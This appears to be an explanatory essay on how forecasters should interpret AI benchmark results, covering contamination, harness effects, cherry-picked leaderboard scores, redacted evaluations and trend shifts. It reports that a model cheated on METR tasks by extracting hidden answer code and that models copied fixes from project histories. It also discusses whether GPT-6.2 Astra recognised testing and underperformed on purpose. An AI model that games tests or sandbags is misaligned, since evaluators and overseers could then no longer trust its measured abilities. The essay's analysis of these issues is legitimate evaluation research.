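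OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault, a test that demanded details the problem never mentioned, makes scores understate capability. One such test required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

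A benchmark is *contaminated* if its problems or answers were in a model's training data, which inflates that model's score. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One problem's hidden tests required a setting that the problem did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the project's later history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of its text and the exact fix. All three models had been trained on at least some of the answers.

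These two errors change what a high score means. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The closer a score gets to 84%, the more likely further gains are to come from remembering what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 near-impossible problems, which were worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record's six-month rise, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

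OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the problems broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. If that is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken problems.

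A model can pass a broken problem because the tests accept an incomplete fix. It can also look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro involved retrieving the fix. When Cursor hid the past changes and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of those problems without retrieving the fix, so the model could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of them itself. A copied answer is therefore poor evidence either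 way about whether a model can solve a problem.

Mathematics benchmarks have errors too. In June 2026 Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its set of very hard problems, to address errors in 42% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier, which now has 43 problems, so the model missed about one. Any difference between that score and scores from before June reflects both changes in the models and corrections to the benchmark. Running the older models again on the corrected problems would separate the two effects.

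### Two scores on the same day

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% on the same games with another harness, at a cost of $18,817.

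The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to find out how well a model performs with its maker's own tools.

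In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness threw away the reasoning of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's argument. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none".

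TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread online, and TNW admits that its own coverage had repeated it. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra therefore still scored about 55 points higher than Sol on the same harness, and the other 37 points of the reported gap came from changing the harness.

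A forecaster who predicted the best score on the standard harness should check her forecast against 62.7%. If she wants to know what customers can do with Astra, the 99.9% is more relevant, but then she should also raise her estimate of Sol, because part of the ability that seemed to arrive in September already existed in July, hidden by a weak set-up. The score compares a model's moves with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48%, so 62.7% doesn't indicate that Astra plays worse than people.

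The harness can even reverse the ranking of two models. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test of personal errands involving emails, calendars and bills. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The choice of model generally mattered more than the harness, but the harness mattered more for stronger models.

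### What to do with answers a model got by cheating

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In a pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR looks for cheating using keyword searches, language models and manual checks.

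METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways. The last column of this table shows where a forecaster would end up if she had expected 8 hours, with an error of one doubling:

| Treatment of cheating | Measured horizon | 95% interval | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 9.9 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 10.8 hours |
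| Count as success | Over 270 hours | — | — |

Counting a cheat as a failure hides capability if the model could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success inflates the score if it could not. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The interval for the 71-hour figure is so wide that she should move only 14% of the way towards it. She therefore ends up in nearly the same place whether METR reports 11 hours or 71. (The intervals are lopsided, so her estimates are approximate.)

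The highest and lowest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, but the interval around the lowest implies an error of less than one doubling. METR's published intervals account for chance variation in tasks and runs, but not for its choice of scoring rule. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This is the same reasoning as in the formula, since a forecaster with a very poor measurement should stay close to what she expected.

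### Few tasks, and tests that are too easy

Running a model more times on each task would not remove most of the noise in METR's results. Models, including GPT-5, often solve a task on every attempt or on none, so much depends on which tasks METR happened to include. Suppose a model always solves 10 of 20 tasks and never solves the other 10. The standard error of its 50% score is 11 percentage points, however many times it attempts each task.

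The noise is worst near the top of the range, where METR has the fewest tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The upper limit of its interval was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so someone who looked only at that figure would have seen no progress.

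METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to set an upper bound on the model's ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which is why the interval around its 12-hour estimate extends much further up than down. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

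When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. A test that is too easy for a model can't show the model's full capability. Suppose the forecaster who expected 8 hours learns only that the true horizon is at least 16. She should discard the part of her forecast below 16 hours and average the rest on a scale of doublings, which gives 23 hours. If she treated "at least 16" as an ordinary measurement of 16, she would get 12.7.

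In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects to claims that Mythos broke METR's chart. He argues that METR runs out of tasks only if 50% success is enough, and that much headroom remains at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, where Mythos's horizon was only a few hours. But stricter thresholds are harder to measure. METR says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a 99% horizon, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if 2% of the tasks are impossible, no model can reach 99%.

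The longer tasks METR added in November should help with the ceiling, but it is harder to measure how long they take humans. METR already relied on experts' guesses of that time for some of its earlier tasks.

Models may also hide ability themselves. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi notes that its scores on some biological tests fell slightly and worries that models may be underperforming on purpose. A slight fall is weak evidence of this, because ordinary noise could also produce one. But a forecaster who thinks deliberate underperformance is plausible should raise the upper end of her ability estimates for tests of dangerous abilities, where a model might have a reason to do badly.

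### Repeated attempts and cost

The programmer Simon Willison quotes a score of 99.2% for GPT-6 Astra on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. The model had up to four attempts at each problem. If every attempt at every problem had the same independent chance *p* of success, then

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.992

and *p* is about 70%. If some problems are easier than others, the average success rate on a single attempt is higher than 70%, but it can't exceed 99.2%. Whether four attempts are fair depends on the use. An attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked can simply keep trying, while someone who asks an agent to pay a bill wants it to work the first time.

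ShellBench measured reliability by running every task three times. Astra had the best overall score, but it succeeded on all three runs for fewer than half of the tasks. The same ability can produce very different scores depending on the scoring rule. A model that succeeds on 79% of independent attempts would succeed on three out of three attempts 49% of the time, and on at least one out of four 99.8% of the time.

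A high score is also weaker evidence about everyday use if it cost an unusual amount of money to achieve. But too small a budget can hide what a model could do, so METR checks whether the model ran out of tokens. Spending more does not always improve the score, as Astra's best run in ARC Prize's standard harness was also its cheapest.

METR has tried to include cost in the measurement. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. METR checked the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 and found that they were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The models' expenditure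 horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

### From the test to real work

Even a perfectly accurate benchmark score describes only the tasks in the benchmark. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares time horizons with data on research inside AI companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

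A factor of 33 is about five doublings. Part of the gap comes from METR's human times. An expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR pays, which alone could account for 3.3 of the doublings. The gap also depends heavily on the 80% threshold. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. When success falls this slowly as tasks get longer, a small error in the success rate produces a large error in the horizon. The kind of work matters more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

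Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for basing its estimates of how long tasks take humans on a very small and unrepresentative sample. If those estimates are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and METR's intervals would not reflect the error. The error would cancel out in comparisons between models, but not in a forecast that AI will automate some job once its horizon reaches a certain length.

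In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) goes further, arguing on philosophical grounds that no scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If he is right, the forecaster's 12.7 hours estimates only a time horizon. To update on whether AI can do research, she still needs a likelihood ratio for that claim.

Other measures help most when their errors have different causes. If a second, equally noisy test also pointed to 16 hours, she should raise her estimate from 12.7 hours to 14 if its errors were independent of METR's, but stay at 12.7 if the two tests shared all their errors. In November, OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no tasks, based on how well a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes it but notes that it ignores all later training and that scores are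 hard to compare between models that divide text into pieces differently. By this measure, OpenAI's models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later training made them far more capable over that period.

Published scores also change. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its time horizons. Suppose it corrected the score the forecaster used from 16 hours to 13. She should redo her update from her original forecast of 8 hours, which gives 11.1. If she instead treated the correction as a new measurement and moved from her current estimate of 12.7 towards 13, she would raise her estimate after learning that the score had been too high.

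## Evidence selected by the developer

Random errors make published scores too high about as often as too low, but only if scores are published regardless of how they turn out. At a launch, much of what the public sees is *filtered evidence*, meaning evidence that reaches people only because someone, here the developer, chose to show it. The event to put into Bayes' rule is then "the developer showed me this score", which can have a very different probability from the score itself.

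*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The buyer cannot look at the box, and the arguer must tell the truth but can leave facts out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the buyer becomes more confident that there is a diamond with each sign he mentions, and forgets that he is omitting others, he can persuade her that almost any box holds one.

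Suppose a company tests a new model on ten independent benchmarks and announces four on which it beats its main rival. A forecaster thinks the model is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning on each benchmark, or ordinary, with a 40% chance. What she should conclude depends on how the company chose the four:

| The company's habit | Likelihood ratio for "strong" | Her new credence |
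|---|---|---|
| It picks four benchmarks before testing and publishes them whatever happens | 9.4 | 90% |
| It announces four wins whenever it has at least four | 1.6 | 62% |
| It announces every win | 0.15 | 13% |

If the company picked the benchmarks in advance, the ratio is (0.7/0.4)⁴. If it announces every win, she can infer that the model lost on the other six, which multiplies the ratio by (0.3/0.6)⁶ and turns good news into bad. Gwern's *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the same point about arguments. Someone who wants to persuade you will use their best argument, so a weak one suggests they have nothing better.

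A reader who ignores the selection will violate conservation of expected evidence. Suppose she raises her credence from 50% to 90% whenever she sees four wins, and the company announces four wins whenever it can. It will be able to do so about 80% of the time, so her average credence afterwards will be at least 73% rather than 50%.

Yudkowsky's companion essay *The Bottom Line* treats the arguer's conclusion as evidence only of who paid him more. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that it is usually harder to argue convincingly for something false. The ratio of 1.6 in the table is weak evidence of this kind, because most ordinary models can manage four wins out of ten but some can't.

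### The best of ten results

Now suppose the company tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. If the errors follow a bell curve, each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. The chance that all ten are below that point is

0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

so the best of ten is as likely as not to be at least 1.5 standard deviations too high. On average it is 1.54 too high. The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

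The forecaster expected a time horizon of 8 hours and saw a measurement of 16, with a typical error of 0.7 doublings. If a developer chose that figure as the best of ten independent measurements, the forecaster should first subtract 1.54 × 0.7, or 1.08 doublings. That leaves 7.6 hours, slightly below her forecast.

This correction applies only to luck that differs between attempts. If all ten scores are too high because the tasks are unrepresentative, choosing the highest does not make that error worse. If some versions are better than others, part of the gain from choosing is real.

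### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena, the organisation that runs it, turns the votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests and found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model before publishing a score for one. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they began the study after noticing that Arena was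 showing Cohere's model to voters less often than rival models.

They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise. The intervals imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high on average.

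Singh and colleagues give larger estimates from simulations, but these are hard to reconcile with each other. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Its own analysis found that scores were inflated by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the best-of-*n* arithmetic, Arena's figure implies a standard deviation between versions of about 5 points, while a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires about 65. Noise alone could not produce a spread that large after thousands of votes, so most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

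New votes can remove the part of a score that is due to luck, because a version chosen for its lucky score is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, goes further and treats any pre-release score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any versions they don't want.

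Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address this cherry-picking, which hides how the rejected versions did and rewards companies for designing models to win votes. In the case of Llama 4, for example, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was customised to appeal to voters. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later said that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. New votes cannot correct for this customisation, because a model built to please voters will also please the next ones.

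Private tests also give developers more of the voters' questions, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena responded that this benchmark has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

### Reading silence

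A missing score can be evidence too. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom analysed a seller who knows the quality of his goods and can prove it or keep quiet, but cannot lie. Suppose a company's benchmark score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If readers assumed that a silent company had an average score of 50, every company with more than 50 would publish. Readers would then expect a silent company to have about 25, so every company with more than 25 would publish too. This continues until every company with a score above zero publishes. Economists call this *unravelling*, and it implies that readers should assume a silent company has the lowest possible score.

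The argument requires readers to know that the company has a score. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it never ran the test. A company that did run it can then hide any score below about 41, because readers can't tell whether it has a score to hide. Some silent companies have no score, and their models would average 50. The others are hiding scores that average 21. The right estimate for a silent company is therefore about 41, so silence is only mildly bad news.

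Other assumptions also fail at AI launches. Publishing a result may harm the developer by revealing trade secrets. Readers may not notice what is missing from a long table. People may also disagree about which results are good, since a model's skill at hacking may attract some customers and alarm a government.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) counted the benchmark scores that four developers left out of their main results tables. The developers reported none of the 28 possible scores on seven benchmarks that test whether a model can use information wherever it appears in a very long text. They reported 20 of 28 on seven benchmarks of coding and independent work. The developer of GLM-5.1 had published results on three of the long-text tests for a small experimental model, to justify a design choice. It evidently knew how to run them, so the lack of results for its main model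 is somewhat suspicious. But since all four developers left these scores out, the omission gives no reason to prefer one of their models to another.

Some missing scores are only weak evidence about a model's ability. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gave no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which the strongest models come close to full marks. These omissions are not a good reason to think the models would do badly on those tests. The study adds that developers may also leave out a test because of its cost or because they prefer to draw attention to something else.

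Ho and colleagues looked for signs that reported scores overstate the models' capabilities. They estimated each model's capability from nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score, and again from ten on which none had. The gap between the two estimates did not differ to a statistically significant degree from the gaps they got by dividing the benchmarks at random. This is mildly reassuring, but a comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss a small bias.

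*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers vary considerably in what they disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers. Developers tended not to say which results would have changed their conclusions. Readers need to know this because a test result can reassure them only if a different result would have raised concern.

### Choosing the test

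A developer that publishes every result can still influence people by choosing which tests to run. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He must report his findings honestly, but he can choose how to investigate.

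An investigation that always revealed the truth would get him 30 convictions. Instead he chooses one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people and clears the other 40. The judge's credence is exactly 50% for the 60 it incriminates, so she convicts them all. Her average credence is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

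which is where she started. The prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions without changing her average credence at all, and no other honest investigation could have changed it either. Nor have her verdicts improved. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been wrong about 30 people, and she is still wrong about 30.

A company that needs a regulator's permission to release a model could choose a safety test in the same way, so that dangerous models pass as often as possible while a pass is still just enough to convince the regulator. This would let the company manipulate the regulator's decisions without changing the regulator's average credence.

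Even the average credence is guaranteed to match the prior only if the audience knows how the test works. If the judge wrongly believed that the investigation never incriminated the innocent, she would be certain of guilt in 60 cases out of 100, and her average credence would be 60%. Readers of a launch announcement often know less about the test than the judge does. OpenAI advertised its o3 model partly on its score on FrontierMath. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, that both sides had kept this secret until the launch, and that only a verbal agreement stopped OpenAI from training on the problems. A reader who thought FrontierMath was an independent test would have used the wrong likelihood ratio to update on the score.

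### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Outside assessors can reduce these problems, but a developer may control what they publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment that METR published in November 2026. METR could disclose how much access it had, whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted parts. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German, adds that METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

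METR saw internal benchmark scores, training records and staff surveys, interviewed about 15 people, and sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to thezvi, this included the analysis of what might stop progress from speeding up further. The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic had denied a small number of its requests.

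Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

A reader who can't see the evidence has to rely on METR's judgement. Suppose she thinks METR would report a large acceleration 80% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there wasn't. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 4, however strong the hidden evidence is. She should not raise her credence again on the grounds that METR saw more than it could publish, because METR already took that evidence into account in reaching its conclusion. Infobae reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic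 who saw the hidden evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reports, which gives some reason to trust it, since its assessments would be much less informative if it only ever praised the company. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

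METR was less concerned about earlier redactions. METR (2025) judged an earlier set of Anthropic's redactions to be justified on balance, and Sato, who works at METR, said that the redactions in METR's GPT-5 report had not affected the report's conclusions. This time METR warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can hold Anthropic to account while it depends on the company's cooperation. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. It disclosed that one of the report's authors had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Under METR's new rules, that person would have had to withdraw from the work.

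### When a company can block a whole report

Blocking publication is different from redacting evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a model is safe. An outside reviewer has an 80% chance of reaching a favourable verdict if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't, and the company will block any unfavourable report. A favourable report should raise the forecaster's credence to 73%, as it would without the veto, because the company would allow that report whether or not the model was safe. If no report appears, her credence should fall to 22%.

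But she can make that second update only if she knows that a review took place. If she doesn't know, she will stay near 50% when the company blocks a report, and over many reviews she will see only the good news. Companies therefore gain much more from a veto when they can also keep the review secret.

Some real agreements have allowed something close to this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that participating companies could not block the report, but could withdraw beforehand without METR telling anyone. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes newer terms, which Anthropic announced in October. Under these terms, reviewers at the lowest level of access need approval before they publish. They included SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons. METR is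 at the highest level, where Anthropic can't veto its findings and may require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public. McCandlish said that the November report was separate from this arrangement. Anthropic still chooses its reviewers.

### Which results are likely to be missing

A forecaster can use a developer's incentives to guess what the unpublished results look like. Customers pay for coding skill, so the unpublished coding scores are probably low, and the forecaster should adjust the published ones downwards. A company that wants permission to release its model would prefer low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so the unpublished scores on those tests are probably high.

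The direction is harder to guess for the speed of AI research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving faster. But the same news makes the company look dangerous. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the news showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic also wants to keep its methods from competitors, which would have been a reason to redact the report whether the acceleration was modest or enormous. The redactions are therefore little evidence about its size, and they give the forecaster no clear reason to move METR's estimate up or down.

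A company also filters evidence when it decides which models to release. Even someone who had seen every score for every public model would have missed the internal models that raised METR's estimate.

OpenAI's more modest figures came with richer data than METR's report. The figures may be right about OpenAI, but OpenAI chose what to measure and publish, so the extra detail does not make them independent. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will soon publish its own analysis. Before it appears, a forecaster can write down what she would expect Anthropic to publish if its research had barely sped up and if it had sped up threefold. If the two predictions are nearly the same, the analysis should hardly change her mind.

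## Telling a continued trend from a change in the rate of progress

Even after correcting a new model's score for measurement error and for the developer's selection, a forecaster may find a larger gain than she expected. The gain could be a random departure from an unchanged trend or the start of a *regime change*, a lasting change in the rate of progress. The difference matters for her timeline. If a milestone is 42 index points away and the index rises by 14 points a year, she expects to wait three years. A one-off jump of 7 points shortens the wait by six months, while a doubling of the rate shortens it by eighteen months.

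### A test with two hypotheses

Take an index that has been rising by 3.5 points a quarter, about the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If its rate of growth has doubled, the average gain is now 7 points. Either way, the gains vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck in one quarter has no effect on the next. The forecaster starts with a credence of 10% that the rate has doubled. With these numbers, the likelihood ratio in favour of a doubled rate is

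likelihood ratio = e^(0.875 × (gain − 5.25))

where e is about 2.718. The 5.25 is halfway between the two predictions, so a gain of that size favours neither. The 0.875 is the gap between the predictions, 3.5, divided by the square of the standard deviation, 4.

In the first quarter the index gains 7 points. The likelihood ratio is 4.6, and her credence in a doubled rate rises from 10% to 34%. Although a doubled rate predicts exactly this gain, she should still consider an unchanged trend about twice as likely. In the next quarter the index gains 4 points. The ratio is 0.33, and her credence falls to 15%. This gain counts against a doubled rate because it is much closer to the old average of 3.5 than to 7, though a news report might call it a second fast quarter because it is above average. If the index had gained 7 points again, her credence would have risen to 70%, and a third such quarter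 would have raised it to 92%.

Other starting points and other amounts of noise give quite different answers:

| Prior | Standard deviation | After a gain of 7 | After a further gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 34% | 15% |
| 1% | 2 points | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 2 points | 66% | 40% |
| 10% | 1 point | 98% | 39% |
| 10% | 3 points | 18% | 12% |

With a standard deviation of 1 point, neither hypothesis explains both quarters well. A gain of 7 is nearly impossible under the old trend, as is a gain of 4 under a doubled rate. She should then suspect an explanation she left out, such as a one-off jump.

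The result also depends on the source of the noise. The calculation assumed that progress itself is faster in some quarters than in others. If the noise instead comes entirely from errors in the scores, a score that is too high makes one gain look too large and the next too small. The gain of 4 is then weaker evidence of a return to the old trend, and she should end at 21% instead of 15%.

A developer can also have a fast quarter because it is catching up with its rivals. Suppose the index covers one company, and the forecaster gives 10% to a lasting change, 20% to a burst of catching up that ends after one quarter, and 70% to the old trend. A gain of 7 is equally likely under the first two, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Her credence in a lasting change rises only to 22%, and catching up becomes the most likely explanation at 44%. A second gain of 7 would raise her credence in a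 lasting change to 57%. She can also look at the best score from any company, which does not rise when a trailing company catches up.

### Massey and Wu's experiments

Cade Massey and George Wu tested how well people make this kind of judgement in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). Participants watched someone draw red and blue balls from a bin. At some point, a second bin with a different mix might replace the first. Participants knew both mixes and the chance of a switch before each draw, and after each ball they estimated the probability that a switch had happened.

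Participants overreacted when the signals were noisy and switches were rare, and underreacted when the signals were clear and switches were common. Massey and Wu concluded that people pay attention mainly to the signal in front of them and too little to the system that produced it. For example, if balls are drawn from a bin that is 60% red, and there is a 2% chance that it was switched before the first draw for one that is 60% blue, drawing a blue ball first should raise the credence in a switch only to 3%. If the bins are instead 90% red and 90% blue, and the chance of a switch is 20%, a blue ball should raise it to 69%. Someone who gives similar answers in both cases will overestimate the chance of a switch in the first and underestimate it in the second.

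One company's score in one quarter is a noisy signal, and lasting changes in the pace of AI have been rare, so the experiments suggest that people will overreact to such a score. A growth rate measured over a year is a clearer signal. If AI is starting to speed up AI research, the pace may also change more often than it used to, and the same habit would lead people to underreact. Forecasters have a harder task than the participants did, because nobody tells them the chance of a switch.

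### The faster trend since 2024

There is good evidence of one earlier change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. A flexible curve can fit past data closely, but it does well in this test only if it also predicts later data.

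Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. The most accurate statistical model across those three used two straight lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all the others. Reasoning models started with a jump above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating did about as well on individual measures, so the data could not show whether progress had settled at a faster steady rate or would keep speeding up.

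WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained recent models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. Epoch AI notes that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers.

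METR's results suggest a similar change at about the same time. METR first reported that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The same report mentioned that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but that estimate rested on only six data points. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its tasks in early 2026, put the growth at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company can keep multiplying its spending on such training very quickly only while that spending is a small part of the total.

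A forecaster who asks whether progress is above trend has to specify which trend. A horizon that doubles every four months is growing 1.75 times as fast as the trend since 2019 but is in line with the trend since 2024.

### One fast quarter at Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and announced the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview two months later. On the company's own index, the AECI, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations. They all fit the fast quarter, so the forecaster has to separate them by what they imply about later ones:

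| Explanation | What should follow |
|---|---|
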